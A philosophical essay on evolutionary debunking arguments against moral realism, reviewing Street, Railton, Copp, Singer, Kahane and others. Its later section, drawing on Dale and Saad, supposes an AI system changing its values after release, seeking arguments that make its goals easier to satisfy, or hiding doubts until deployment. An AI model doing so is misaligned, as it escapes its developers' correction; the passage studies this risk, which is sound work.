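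Hull explains in *Tracking the Moral Truth* why every evolutionary account of how we track moral truth needs a moral assumption. Selection can explain why people believe that cooperation is good, and it is an empirical fact that cooperation promotes wellbeing. But to conclude that cooperation really is good, one also has to assume that promoting wellbeing is good, which no fact about evolution establishes.

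Knut Skarsaune tries to avoid assuming anything by considering two possibilities. If pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad, then selection led us towards moral truth, because it made us approve of many of the things we enjoy. If pleasure isn't usually good, our beliefs about value are badly wrong, and a realist should accept scepticism. Skarsaune argues that evolution creates no additional problem for realism in either case. The weakness of his argument is that it doesn't show which possibility is true, so it leaves open whether we have moral knowledge.

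Street had already challenged the idea that pain is bad independently of our attitudes. If pain is a type of sensation that someone could in principle enjoy, then a patient with a broken leg could take a drug that makes the sensation pleasant, and it seems wrong to insist that he would still have a reason to stop it. If instead a sensation only counts as pain when the sufferer sees it as something to avoid, then its badness depends on an attitude, which Street regards as a concession to the anti-realist.

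She may be drawing this conclusion too quickly. She accepts that Hitler's own attitudes made him depraved, and that a realist can still regard his depravity as an independent moral truth. A realist could similarly say that a sensation is bad because the sufferer hates it, and that the principle behind this judgement holds whatever anyone thinks of it. The evolutionary question would then be how we came to know the principle.

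### Does the argument prove too much?

The complaint that third-factor explanations beg the question seems fair, but it may apply to much more than moral realism. In *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, Vavova considers the demand that people keep a belief only if they have a good reason to think it true that doesn't rely on any of the beliefs under suspicion. People can check their eyes against their ears, but if they have to set aside everything they have learned through any sense, they have nothing left to check with, and they must give up the theory of evolution too. The demand therefore leads to general scepticism without any appeal to evolution.

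Street answers that perception can pass a test that moral judgement fails. It would be useless to argue that there are six chairs in the room, that evolution gave us the capacity to judge this, and that the capacity is therefore reliable. A better account is that creatures can run into medium-sized objects, eat them or be eaten by them, so those that detected such objects accurately left more descendants. This account also relies on perception, but it describes how accuracy helped. Street thinks third-factor accounts resemble the useless argument about the chairs.

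Berker disagrees. In *Applications in Metaethics*, he compares the account of perception to a book of unknown origin about a forgotten period of history. Halfway through, readers find a claim that people carefully checked such books and destroyed the inaccurate ones. Berker thinks this claim gives no reason to trust the book. If he is right, perception and moral judgement are in the same position, since we can't vindicate any basic faculty without using it. This doesn't show that moral judgement is reliable, but it means that a realist doesn't have to meet a standard that nothing else meets.

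Debunkers can respond by claiming positive evidence that our moral beliefs are mistaken. Vavova thinks this is the better way to understand their argument, but it creates another problem for them, because nobody can tell that adaptive beliefs differ from true moral beliefs without some idea of which moral beliefs are true. If people set aside all their moral views, they can't rule out that morality requires exactly what selection favoured. If they keep some, they can compare them with what selection would produce, and they will find some agreement as well as some conflict. In *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision*, Vavova turns this into a general dilemma. Either there is no evidence of error to worry about, or people who have such evidence can use the rest of their moral beliefs to correct themselves.

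Koon (2021), in *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking*, rebuilds the debunking argument to answer Street's and Joyce's critics, using calibrationism. On this view, people's confidence in a judgement should match how reliable they would expect themselves to be, setting aside the reasoning behind it. If a doctor who hasn't slept learns that she got half her diagnoses wrong after an earlier sleepless night, she should be less confident in this morning's diagnosis, even if she can't find anything wrong with it. According to Koon, selection favoured the moral sense chiefly because it helped small groups to cooperate, whereas it favoured vision because it gave accurate information about surroundings. Someone who learned only that a faculty had evolved to promote cooperation would have little reason to expect it to be accurate about independent moral facts.

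This is a better argument than one that only asks for a reason to trust our moral beliefs, because it starts from something specific about the moral sense. But calibrationism is controversial, and Vavova's question remains. The doctor can count her mistakes because later tests reveal them, but nobody has a comparable record for moral judgement. To treat cooperation as a poor guide to moral truth, a person needs some view about what morality requires. If they have set all such views aside, it isn't clear why they should expect their moral judgements to be unreliable rather than have no idea whether they are.

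Kahane asks how far debunking spreads within ethics. The psychologist Joshua Greene has suggested that people neglect distant strangers only because our ancestors never met any. This seems to support extending our concern to them, but selection also explains why we care about anyone at all. An egoist could therefore use the same argument against all altruism, and someone else could then use it against self-interest. If nobody can justify any claim about reasons, Joyce also loses his practical reason for keeping morality as a useful fiction.

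Kahane doesn't think this refutes the argument, since a conclusion can be unwelcome and still true. He doubts that evolution explains all our values, because they vary so much between and within cultures. If selection shaped some values more than others, it may be sensible to lower our confidence in each in proportion to selection's influence on it. We would then need to work out which values to distrust.

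Street's own theory may also be vulnerable to the evolutionary challenge. On her view, what Ann has reason to do depends on Ann's attitudes, so Street can explain why Ann is usually right about her own reasons. But people also judge each other's reasons, and the truth of Bob's judgement about Ann doesn't depend on Bob's attitudes. Bob could find out what Ann values and apply Street's theory to her, but he would first need to know that the theory is true. In *Does Evolutionary Psychology Show That Normativity Is Mind-Dependent?*, Berker (2014) argues that Street's case for the theory relies on intuitions about value, which selection may have shaped too. He concludes that we can learn little from evolutionary facts about whether values depend on minds.

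### Is mathematics in the same position?

Selection presumably shaped our basic mathematical judgements, but few people conclude from this that we have no reason to believe that one plus one is two. Joyce thinks mathematics differs from morality here because the explanation of why the mathematical belief was useful presupposes that it is true. An ancestor who saw one lion go behind a bush and then another was safer believing that two lions were there than one, because there were two.

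Justin Clarke-Doane replies that facts about lions are enough to explain our ancestor's survival. There was a lion behind the bush, a different lion behind the bush, and no others. We can say this without mentioning numbers. Mathematical realists hold that there are also independent facts about numbers, but those facts seem to contribute no more to our ancestor's survival than moral facts do to feeding children. So if the evolutionary argument defeats moral realism, it should defeat mathematical realism too.

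The parallel with mathematics is persuasive to a point, but debunkers can respond in two ways. They can accept the result and give up mathematical realism too. Or they can argue that mathematics has independent support, because physicists use it in their best theories and can test those theories' predictions. The second response depends on the claim that moral facts have no comparable explanatory role, so evolution becomes only part of the debunkers' case.

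### Reasoning that outgrew its origin

Other defenders of realism accept that selection shaped our first moral responses and argue that reasoning has since taken us beyond them. Parfit proposed that selection favoured the ability to respond to reasons in humans, as it favoured speed in cheetahs. Street treats this as a version of the tracking account, so she asks why recognising reasons, rather than behaving in useful ways, would have helped anyone reproduce.

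In *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy*, William FitzPatrick compares moral beliefs with a competent person's mathematical beliefs. Evolution, psychology and upbringing may all help explain why a mathematician believes a theorem, but an explanation that left out her grasp of the proof would be incomplete. If there are moral truths and good reasons for believing them, the same could hold for moral beliefs, even if selection didn't favour moral insight. Hull makes a related point by distinguishing the process of selection from its products. Natural selection can't see, but it produced animals that can, so its failure to track moral truth doesn't prove that people can't track it.

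Street considers whether moral insight could be a by-product of some other useful ability. Our capacity for astrophysics is a by-product, since understanding stars didn't help our ancestors survive. But it grew out of basic abilities to model physical surroundings, and selection plausibly favoured accuracy in those. Street asks what the corresponding basic ability would be for ethics. If it involved some grasp of independent value, the realist has to explain why selection favoured it. If it had nothing to do with value, the highly specialised capacity for moral insight arose by accident, which seems to her about as likely as an eye arising as a side effect of something unrelated.

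Her comparison with the eye may exaggerate the problem, because moral reasoning doesn't have to be a separate organ. General reasoning can expose an inconsistency or show that two cases don't differ in the way someone thought. But it has to work with the moral premises people already have. Physicists also began with poor intuitions, for instance about falling objects, but experiments corrected them. FitzPatrick's argument blocks the claim that evolution alone must explain our moral beliefs, but it is conditional and doesn't establish that anyone has grasped a moral truth.

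### Agents selected under other conditions

These replies aim to show that people alive today can have moral knowledge. Anyone who hopes that value drift will lead towards the truth also needs a claim about successors whom selection will shape differently. The challenge carries over easily to these successors, but not all of the replies do. Vavova points out in her survey *Evolutionary Debunking of Moral Realism* (2014) that the particular evolutionary story is replaceable. Copying among uploaded minds could take the place of natural selection among hominids.

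Enoch's explanation still applies in part. Selection anywhere is likely to produce agents that favour whatever helps them or their copies persist, and if survival is somewhat good, they will be right about that. But the colony's founders and their descendants agree that survival is good and disagree about strangers, and Enoch's premise doesn't show whose view of strangers is closer to the truth. Among our ancestors, the pressure to survive also favoured concern for others, because people depended on neighbours they would meet again. Agents that could prosper alone might value survival just as much without that concern.

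Wielenberg's account gives a firmer guarantee, but only about rights. If having certain faculties gives an agent rights, then any future agent that has those faculties and believes it has rights is correct. Selection might still favour agents that have the faculties but never form the belief, or that recognise rights only in their own copies. On Skarsaune's account, agents that feel pleasure may be right that their pleasure is good. Caligula could be right about this too, but that would not help his victims. The explanation does not apply to agents that feel neither pleasure nor pain.

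Vavova's defence allows people to keep trusting their moral beliefs until they have reason to think them mistaken. The colony's descendants could use the same defence for their own beliefs, so it can't show that the change brought the colony closer to the truth. It can even support pessimism, because someone who is entitled to believe that strangers matter, and who knows that selection removes people who act on that belief, has evidence that later generations will get this wrong.

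Clarke-Doane argues that evolution poses the same problem for realists about morality and realists about mathematics. This leaves open whether bad moral beliefs would cause the kind of failures that correct bad arithmetic. Agents that build bridges or divide resources will need to count correctly under almost any conditions, and there would be more reason for optimism if morality were like mathematics in this respect.

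The appeal to reasoning seems to be the reply that applies to the widest range of agents, because many selective conditions would favour intelligent agents, and intelligent agents can examine their values. But it works only if reasoning leads different kinds of agent to similar conclusions. *Reason monolithism* (2023) attributes an assumption of this sort to T. M. Scanlon's realism, which doesn't rely on a tracking relation. The paper objects that his view requires the faculty of reason to have only one possible form, and that this is scientifically implausible.

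Even if all intelligent agents could reason their way to the same moral truth, selection would still favour those that ignored it wherever acting on it left them with fewer successors, as giving did in the colony.

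## Could selection track moral facts if they are natural facts?

Street found it unclear how perceiving a duty could have helped anyone reproduce, but naturalists can suggest an answer. If wrongness consists in harm to people's welfare, or in whatever makes cooperation break down, then wrong acts have ordinary effects, as bad food does. Creatures that noticed these effects might have done better than creatures that didn't, so moral truth could have affected survival.

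### Railton's feedback

Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) begins with what is good for one person. Lonnie, a traveller, feels ill and craves milk, which makes him worse. He happens to buy a bottle of 7-Up, recovers, and over several trips comes to want clear liquids whenever he is ill abroad. Railton holds that something is good for a person if he would want himself to seek it once he was fully informed and rational. Lonnie's wants move towards what is good for him without his ever working out what that is, because acting on the wrong ones leaves him feeling bad.

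Morality also involves claims about what ought to happen, and it is less obvious how those could explain anything. Railton gives the example of a roof that collapsed under snow because its rafters ought to have been thicker. This explanation works because everyone wants roofs to stay up, and snow brings down those that are too weak. He thinks claims about how societies ought to be can explain events in the same way. On his view, a social arrangement is right to the extent that it matches what people would rationally approve if they were fully informed and counted the interests of everyone affected equally.

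A society that ignores some group's interests falls short of this standard, and Railton expects its morale to drop and its authority to become less effective, perhaps while everyone still believes the society is just. In that case, the unfairness itself would explain these problems, since nobody yet believes the society is unfair. Later the group and its allies may press for fuller recognition, as people did when they opposed feudal estates and limits on voting and collective bargaining. Norms would then improve as Lonnie's wants did, in response to problems.

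He predicts that this will work best where almost anyone can hurt almost anyone else. Bans on theft, aggression and promise-breaking fit the prediction, since societies agreed on them more readily than they agreed to oppose slavery or caste. But he calls his own history sketchy and one-sided, and claims only an uneven long-run trend towards including groups that can mobilise to some degree. Plantation slavery in the New World, for example, began late in history and lasted for centuries.

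### Goods that support one another

Richard Boyd, another naturalist, instead identifies goodness with a cluster of things that meet important human needs, such as friendship, health, autonomy and shared work. They form a cluster because, in favourable conditions, each makes the others easier to obtain. Friends look after each other in illness, for example, and healthy people can work together. Boyd thinks attitudes such as mutual respect, and institutions such as democracy, help hold the cluster together.

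Selection could respond to goods like these, because a population that loses one of them is liable to lose others. However, goods that support each other in one person's life may conflict with the goods of other people. A slave owner's health, leisure and friendships may support one another while depending on what he takes from his slaves.

In *Morality in a Natural World*, Copp regards naturalism as the default view, but one to abandon if it can't explain why moral claims have authority over what people do. On his society-centred account, an act is wrong, roughly, if the moral code that would best enable a society to meet its needs forbids it. Those needs include surviving, cooperating internally and living at peace with neighbours, so groups that got these badly wrong would tend to disappear.

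### A rough map of cooperation

In *Evolution and Moral Realism*, Sterelny and Fraser (2017) argue in more detail that selection has tracked facts of this kind. For them, a moral truth is a maxim that belongs to a near-optimal set of norms. If people adopted such a set, it would produce large gains from cooperation and share those gains fairly enough to give almost everyone an incentive to keep cooperating. There may be several such sets, depending on a group's size and way of life.

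They describe how people could come to hold such norms because the norms work. People choose whom to cooperate with, and the most reliable way to seem trustworthy is often to be trustworthy. Children notice how their behaviour makes others feel, helped by emotions that long selection for cooperation has shaped. In a mixed society, people can watch neighbours who live by other norms and see who enjoys mutual help and who is stuck in feuds. Groups whose norms keep the peace also tend to outlast those whose norms don't.

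Sterelny and Fraser compare the result to ancient astronomy. People in the ancient Mediterranean were wrong about most general questions in astronomy, and counted the sun and moon as planets, but they could navigate and keep calendars by the sky. If the seasons had been related differently to the length of the day, they would have noticed and believed something else. Beliefs about witches had no such connection to the world. Burning witches didn't save the crops, and if persecution ever strengthened a community, any other accusation against the victims would have worked as well.

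Moral beliefs pass this test only in part. People have strong incentives to share their community's norms whether or not those norms are good. Where everyone expects men and women not to mix, for instance, someone who ignores the rule suffers for it. Elites also influence moral opinion in their own favour, and Sterelny and Fraser suggest that small, fairly equal bands of foragers may have tracked moral truth better than the first states did. Much of this is conjecture, but it explains why moral opinion could be partly true yet unreliable.

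Sterelny and Fraser think that if cooperation had required wide support for cruel punishment, people would have felt differently about cruelty. They offer this as evidence of tracking, since beliefs would have changed with the facts. The difficulty is that, on their account, the norms that best supported cooperation would have been the true ones, so support for cruel punishment would also have been right. They accept in a footnote that taking pleasure in the pain of freeloaders might belong to an optimal set of norms in some circumstances.

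### Artiga's defence of tracking

Street preferred to explain moral beliefs by the useful behaviour they produced rather than by their truth. Artiga (2015) argues in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* that both explanations can be correct, and responds to the three usual objections to tracking theories.

One objection is that an explanation without moral facts is simpler. Artiga replies that Street's dilemma is about what follows if realism is true, so it already assumes moral facts, and the claim that beliefs track them doesn't add to what we assume exists. He imagines a critic who rejects angels because a world without them is simpler, then repeats the same objection by arguing that a world where beliefs track angels is less simple than one where they don't.

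Another objection is that moral facts have no effects, so nobody could gain from representing them. Artiga points out that realists faced this problem before anyone made evolutionary arguments. Naturalists can also reply that if moral facts consist of natural facts, they plausibly have the same effects as those facts.

The remaining objection is that useful behaviour explains the spread of moral beliefs better than truth does. Artiga answers it with theories of how representation evolves. Fine hairs at the rear of a cockroach respond to moving air, which often means an approaching predator, and the cockroach runs the other way. Selection kept this mechanism both because the signal was often accurate and because it made the cockroach run, since neither would have been useful without the other. So the fact that a belief in parental duty made parents feed their children doesn't show that its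 truth was irrelevant.

Artiga claims only that the objections fail, not that moral beliefs track moral facts. His cockroach example also suggests a difficulty. The cockroach's alarm represents a predator because predators made running useful. The belief in parental duty was useful because children who were fed lived to have children of their own. By the same reasoning, that belief may represent a fact about reproduction. It would then track a moral fact only if the fact about reproduction is itself a moral fact or reliably accompanies one.

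### Which natural facts are the moral ones?

Street replies that selection also shaped the judgements naturalists would use to identify the moral facts. She takes naturalism's leading defenders to hold that our best moral theory will pick out these facts. People would start from judgements they already accept, such as that Hitler was depraved, and look for the natural facts that fit them best. Because selection influenced those judgements, it may have led people to track natural facts of one kind when the moral facts are of another. It is hard to see how knowing the difference would have helped our ancestors to reproduce.

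A naturalist can answer that our ancestors could have responded to welfare without knowing that morality is about it, just as they found water without knowing what it was made of. This is a fair answer if morality is about welfare. Railton concedes in a footnote that his historical patterns are too coarse to separate his theory from close rivals, such as one that gives some weight to fair shares as well as to totals. Looking for whatever best explains moral behaviour doesn't help much either. In *A Biological Alternative to Moral Explanations*, Millum (2008) uses the biological function of morality to identify a natural kind that could fill the explanatory role that naturalists give to moral facts.

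Railton's and Copp's theories give different verdicts on the colony where giving to strangers died out. Railton's standard counts everyone affected, so the founders were probably nearer the truth. Copp's depends on what the society needs, and giving to distant people who will never repay the society may not help meet those needs, so the descendants may be nearer. Both theories appeal to natural facts with real effects, but we can't tell from those effects which facts are the moral ones.

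Copp answered the Darwinian dilemma directly, arguing that the facts that helped our ancestors reproduce were roughly the facts about what their societies needed, so moral beliefs would roughly fit the truth. According to Artiga, this may not be enough, because Street already grants the overlap and asks what explains it. Street also concluded, in a sentence that the forum commenter Angra Mainyu quotes, that Copp's view is not "normative realist in the sense targeted by the Darwinian Dilemma". So a naturalist may avoid her argument, but perhaps only by claiming less than the realists she set out to refute.

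On Boyd's theory, "good" refers to whatever property causally regulates people's use of the word over time, much as "water" refers to the stuff people were drinking before anyone knew any chemistry. Horgan and Timmons (1992), in *Troubles on moral twin earth*, challenge theories of this kind with a thought experiment about a planet very like ours. Its people also call acts right and wrong, and praise and blame each other accordingly, but a different natural property regulates their use of these words.

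The blog post *Moral Twin Earth* (2011) supposes that on Earth this property is maximising happiness, while on the other planet it might be conformity to certain duties, whatever the consequences. An Earthling says that it would be right to break a promise because more people would be happy, and a visitor says that it would be wrong. If Boyd's theory is correct, both may be speaking truly about different properties, so they don't disagree. Yet they seem to. By contrast, if the visitors used "water" for another chemical, both sides would soon see that they had been talking about two substances.

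Freiman (2014), in *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth*, describes the Moral Twin Earth thought experiment as a threat to the possibility of naturalist realism, which may be too strong. *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* identifies the target as the causal theory of reference, which many naturalists use but naturalism doesn't strictly require. *Return to Moral Twin Earth* (2002) replies that the example becomes unconvincing with its details filled in. It also proposes that the two speakers disagree about what to do in the end, not about which acts have the natural property. Horgan and Timmons, in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*, defend the original intuition against another philosopher's attempt to debunk it. The argument depends heavily on that intuition, so people who lack it have little reason to give up the causal theory.

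The same question arises within a single population, because a society's values can drift until it differs from its founders as Moral Twin Earth differs from Earth. After a hundred generations, some new property may regulate the colonists' use of "duty". If a word refers to whatever property regulates its use, their beliefs about duty are now about the new property and may well be largely true. Drift could then hardly lead a society away from moral truth, because the moral truth would change as the society did, but it also couldn't correct the founders' mistakes. A naturalist who fixes the moral property in advance, for instance as everyone's welfare, can say that the colony went wrong, but she then needs a reason to expect selection to keep favouring beliefs about that property.

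### When the ignored can't resist

Railton's feedback is the most explicit reason offered for thinking that selection could track moral facts, but a simple calculation shows its weakness. Suppose a society gains ten units a year by ignoring a group, and gives way only when the expected cost of resistance is higher. If the group has an even chance of causing a loss of 30 units in a year, the expected cost is 15 and the society does better to give way. If the chance is one in five, the expected cost is six and the society does better to carry on. Harm to the group affects this calculation only if it makes resistance more likely or more costly.

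According to Moral Apologetics' *John Hare’s God’s Command, 8.4, "Transcending our Evolutionary Situation without God"*, David Hume conceded that if the people we exploited were too weak to harm us, no abstract principle of justice would move us to stop, even if they resented it. Compassion might, but it is limited.

Farmed animals are in this position. A hen's distress affects the farmer only through lost income, so a hen that suffers but lays well puts no pressure on him. Human allies can exert pressure for her, but that depends on their sympathy, which selection would have to favour. It is also unclear whether hens count in Railton's theory, since he describes its point of view as impartial but human. If they don't, ignoring them isn't a failure to track his moral facts. Many people would take that as evidence that he has identified the wrong facts as moral.

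Future people can't complain about decisions made now. Railton recognises that they and children can't mobilise, and compares them to a person's own future self, which can't put pressure on the present one either. People look after their future selves because they identify with them, and he thinks concern for later generations works similarly. Selection favours such concern to some extent, because people who care about their own descendants tend to have more of them, but it gives much less support to concern for the descendants of strangers. And if a society ruins the land its great-grandchildren will need, the people who made the decision won't live to learn from the results.

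A mind designed not to complain is a harder case. Railton allows that socialisation can stop people's wants from reflecting their interests, so that they feel no frustration when others ignore those interests. A designer could do this far more thoroughly. If the mind would object to its treatment once it was fully informed, its makers are ignoring its interests, but no unrest will reveal this. Buyers would presumably prefer such minds, so selection would make them more common.

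The designer might instead make a mind that would want to serve even with full information. Railton's theory implies that nobody is ignoring this mind's interests, because a thing's interests are what it would want for itself with full information. Someone who thinks autonomy is good regardless of what anyone wants will disagree. No amount of feedback could settle the dispute, because the contented servant behaves the same way on either view.

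Selection can therefore track a natural moral property only while being right about that property is correlated with success. Among neighbours of similar strength it often is, which may be why so many societies forbid theft and aggression. The correlation weakens once one side can prosper without the other, even though the natural facts about welfare are as real as before.

### Goodness known through experience

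Other realists claim that experience itself shows which facts are the moral ones. The philosopher Sharon Hewitt Rawlette argues that pleasure feels good and pain feels bad, and that people get their idea of goodness from this feeling. On her view, the felt quality is a real feature of experience, and anyone who has it knows it directly. Her account therefore doesn't need evolved beliefs to match facts outside experience by luck.

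This gives her a good but limited answer to debunking. Street points out that a creature that relished the feeling of its bones breaking would leave few descendants, which explains why broken bones hurt. But if such a creature existed, its relish would still feel good, so selection would have determined only what caused the pleasure, not whether pleasure is good.

Street argues that the badness of pain depends on the sufferer's attitude, and she extends this argument to pleasure. As evidence that the attitude can change without the sensation, she cites patients who say, after certain drugs or operations, that they feel the same sensation as before but it no longer bothers them. Rawlette could reply that these patients have lost the felt badness, which was part of the experience and not a judgement about it. The patients' reports are consistent with both views, so they don't decide the issue.

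Even if Rawlette is right, selection may not preserve the knowledge of goodness that people get from experience. Railton expects evolution to attach pleasure to behaviour that helps a creature survive and flourish, and pain to the opposite. He adds that people evolved in conditions unlike today's, so what drives them now may not be what would please them most. Selection keeps pleasure because pleasure helps steer behaviour. If agents without feelings could steer their behaviour as well using fewer resources, they might replace those that feel, and nobody left would know from experience what goodness was.

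Agents that do feel pleasure directly experience only their own. To conclude that a stranger's pleasure is also good, a colonist has to reason that her own pleasure is good because of how it feels, not because it is hers, and that the stranger's feels much the same. Clever successors could follow this simple argument. But the keepers in the colony enjoyed their dinners as much as the givers did, and they left more successors without drawing the conclusion.

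Selection can even work against agents who act on their own pleasure. If a colonist finds a harmless drug that gives constant bliss and does nothing but take it, she may be right that her life is full of something good. But she will leave few descendants, and the next generation will come mostly from people who cared more about other things.

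## Does debunking count against present values as well as future ones?

Suppose one of the colony's founders could foresee the next hundred generations. She might dismiss her descendants' indifference to strangers because it spread for reasons unrelated to whether strangers matter. But a descendant could make the same complaint about her sympathy for strangers, which selection among her own ancestors produced. If being a product of selection discredits the descendants' indifference, it also discredits the values she used to condemn it.

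Debunking can't show that either belief is false, so it favours neither. If the founder began 90 per cent sure that strangers matter and a debunking argument brought her down to 50, she would no longer have grounds for calling the change in values a loss, but she wouldn't have grounds for calling it an improvement either. A realist who wants to use debunking only against future values has to find a relevant difference between the selection that shaped the founder and the selection that shaped her descendants.

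Selection might shape future values more than it shaped present ones. Our present values owe something to argument and reflection, and the values of a population of fast-copying agents might owe much less to them. In that case we should trust those agents' values less than ours, because of how those values arose, not when. By the same reasoning, a later population that competed little and argued for centuries could reasonably distrust our values.

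Future selection might also differ in kind from past selection, since agents that can prosper alone may lose the concern for others that our ancestors needed. People who think morality is largely about concern for others will find this reassuring about their own values, even though they hold that view of morality partly because their ancestors depended on neighbours.

### Which values should AI systems have?

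The problem becomes practical when people choose values for AI systems. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, ask how debunking affects alignment, the task of making AI systems act on appropriate values. Many proposals aim to align these systems with human preferences. If selection distorted those preferences, developers who succeeded in this would pass the distortion on to systems that may become much more powerful than people.

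How much this matters depends on the debunking argument. Global arguments, such as Street's and Joyce's, apply to every value in some domain, while local arguments apply to particular values, such as the belief that humans matter more than other animals. Dale and Saad think global arguments pose the clearest threat but are arguably the least plausible, because it may be more reasonable to reject such an argument than to overturn so many beliefs. Local arguments can still leave gaps in someone's views. Someone who stops believing that humans matter more than other beings may have no view about how humans compare with AI systems, and a developer may need one.

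It also matters whether an argument leaves room for correction. If people can work out how selection distorted a value, they can give AI systems the corrected version. If they can't, they might rely on values that the argument doesn't affect, or use AI systems only where the doubtful values make no difference. The most ambitious argument that Dale and Saad consider concludes that our values are deeply and universally mistaken, and that we can't correct them. Its premises support at most the conclusion that our values lose their justification, but that would still be serious. Developers couldn't avoid the problem by telling an AI system to follow the true moral theory, whatever it is, because choosing that instruction is itself a value judgement.

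Even an unsound argument can affect what someone should do. Dale and Saad imagine an engineer whose values are correct but whose evidence misleadingly supports the ambitious argument. It seems wrong to say she should build her values into an AI system anyway. Some philosophers disagree because they think what people ought to do doesn't depend on their evidence. Dale and Saad object that evidence should guide action.

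Anti-realism does not fully protect present values from debunking. Suppose moral truth is whatever people's attitudes would settle into after fully informed reflection, and someone believes that wasting food is always wrong. If learning how that attitude evolved would lead them to drop it on reflection, then evidence about its evolution is evidence that the belief is false.

### How an argument could change an AI system's values

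An AI system that never encountered a debunking argument in training might encounter one after release and change its values. Hiding the arguments probably wouldn't work, because a highly capable system could find or reconstruct them. Dale and Saad add that a system might notice the gap in its information and infer that the missing arguments would justify changing its values.

Developers could instead train a system to accept some debunking arguments and reject others, but the system might generalise badly. If it learned to reject bias in favour of one's own species because the bias grew out of tribalism, it might reject special concern for friends and family for the same reason. It might also look for arguments that would make its values easier to satisfy. Or it might put off considering an argument until after its release, as a child in a strictly religious home might put off exploring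 her doubts until she leaves.

An AI system that rejected human values because of their origin would have a similar reason to doubt its own. Humans chose its initial values, and humans are evolved creatures who often influence other people's values for reasons unrelated to truth.

Dale and Saad conclude that AI systems should err on the side of changing their values too little, because responding badly to debunking arguments could make a safe system dangerous, while responding well wouldn't make a dangerous system safe. This gives people a reason to protect present values even if they are no truer than future ones. Changing values slowly also gives people time to notice and correct mistakes.

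They propose a parliament of AI systems with different outlooks, which could act only when most or all of its members agreed. In a small test, developers might give three copies of GPT-4, an OpenAI model, the views of a utilitarian, a defender of common-sense morality, and a deontologist, who thinks that some acts are wrong even when they have the best consequences. The developers would invent evidence that selection explains why people think early death is bad, then ask the three to vote on killing a fictional person in return for a slightly larger budget. The parliament passes the test if at least one member votes against the killing.

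Dale and Saad accept that this approach suits only decisions where temporary inaction is fairly safe, which excludes driving on a motorway. It also needs members that fail independently. If each had a one in ten chance of accepting a bad argument, three independent members would all accept it about once in a thousand cases. Three copies of one model might share the same weaknesses, so they could all accept it almost one time in ten. Dale and Saad suggest varying the architecture and training data as well as the instructions, and they leave experiments to show whether the approach works.

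### Does impartial benevolence escape?

The best-known attempt to break the symmetry is de Lazari-Radek and Singer's *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason* (2012). They start from a problem that the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick could not solve. He found it rational both to pursue one's own good and to treat everyone's good as equally important, but he could find no reason to prefer one principle when they conflicted.

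De Lazari-Radek and Singer argue that evolution can explain why people favour themselves and their families, but not why anyone believes in impartial benevolence. People who act on that belief tend to leave fewer descendants, as the colony's givers did. A better explanation is that reasoning helped our ancestors solve practical problems and, as a side effect, let people recognise some truths that don't help anyone survive.

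If they are right, the founder can tell her descendant that selection explains his indifference but not her belief that strangers matter as much as neighbours, so the change was a loss. But this answer also makes the future look worse. Her belief is protected from debunking because acting on it reduces reproductive success, which also leads selection to remove people who act on it.

Crisp (2025), in a paper also titled *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, replies that evolution should produce a bias towards oneself and one's relatives, which is neither pure egoism nor pure benevolence. Egoism therefore resists debunking at least as well as benevolence does. Singer and de Lazari-Radek had already conceded part of this point in *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism* (2016). They quote the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, who joked that he would die for two brothers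 or eight cousins, which an egoist wouldn't necessarily do. His numbers reflect the fact that brothers share about half their genes and first cousins an eighth.

Singer and de Lazari-Radek answer that looking after oneself usually increases reproductive success, while helping strangers at one's own expense usually reduces it, so egoism is closer to what selection favours. The comparison seems right, and they describe the argument as persuasive but not decisive.

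Crisp has since become more doubtful about egoism for reasons that do not rely on evolution. He imagines one planet where rational beings sacrifice value for no reason and another where they give up their own good for others without caring whose good it is. The first group seems to him more open to the charge of irrationality. He also finds it more plausible than he once did that there is no lasting self, which would make an egoist's special concern for her own future harder to defend.

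Another problem is that lacking an evolutionary explanation doesn't make a belief credible. Selection doesn't explain why someone might think only left-handed people's happiness matters, but nobody would count that in the belief's favour. De Lazari-Radek and Singer need the further claim that reason supports impartial benevolence. But people who feel sure they owe more to their own children can also claim the support of reason.

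### The trouble with pain

Kahane (2014) makes a more damaging objection in *Evolution and Impartiality*. Impartial benevolence requires people to give equal weight to everyone's good, but it doesn't settle what is good for them. Most utilitarians would add that suffering is bad, but that belief has one of the most obvious evolutionary explanations, as Street illustrates with the example of a creature that enjoyed broken bones.

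If evolution discredits favouring one's family, then by the same reasoning it discredits the belief that suffering is bad. Beliefs that selection seems less likely to have favoured would survive, such as the view that the best life is one of ascetic contemplation or celibate devotion to God. A founder who relied only on these beliefs could be sure that strangers matter equally and still have no reason to relieve their pain.

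De Lazari-Radek and Singer suggested that if evolution discredits every theory of wellbeing, the theories are back on equal terms. Kahane compares this to a cult whose members disagree about why their leader is great. If they discover that brainwashing produced all their opinions of him, they have lost their reason to think him great at all, so they shouldn't simply resume the argument.

A utilitarian could instead deny that an origin in selection discredits a belief, perhaps using a third-factor explanation. Kahane points out that defenders of partiality could do the same. Giving up realism would protect the belief that pain is bad from debunking, but it would also protect partiality, and moral truths built from human attitudes are unlikely to be impartial. A mixed view might avoid this by holding that what is good for a person depends on her attitudes, while the duty to count everyone equally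 doesn't. The descendant could accept the first claim and reject the second, so defenders of the mixed view would still have to show that reason supports impartiality.

Bramble (2017), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments and Our Shared Hatred of Pain*, defends de Lazari-Radek and Singer by questioning whether selection explains our hatred of pain and our belief that it is bad. A creature that already hates pain gains little by also believing that pain is bad. Selection may not have produced the hatred either. Perhaps early creatures hated pain because it was bad, and selection then favoured those that happened to feel pain when injured.

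Bramble admits that pain and the hatred of pain might instead have evolved together as an efficient way to avoid many kinds of harm. He finds this implausible because any feeling could then have served this purpose, whereas pain seems to deserve our hatred. But how pain seems to us is weak evidence about how our hatred of it evolved, since creatures that evolved to hate a feeling might also find that it seemed to deserve hatred. His proposal shows that the belief about pain is harder to debunk than Kahane suggests, but not that it is safe from debunking.

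### Do AI models provide independent evidence?

The founder and her descendant could make progress if they found agents whose moral judgements had a different origin. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, may not qualify, even though kin selection didn't shape them directly. They learn from enormous amounts of human writing, and developers then adjust them to give answers that people approve of, so human evolution may have influenced their moral judgements indirectly.

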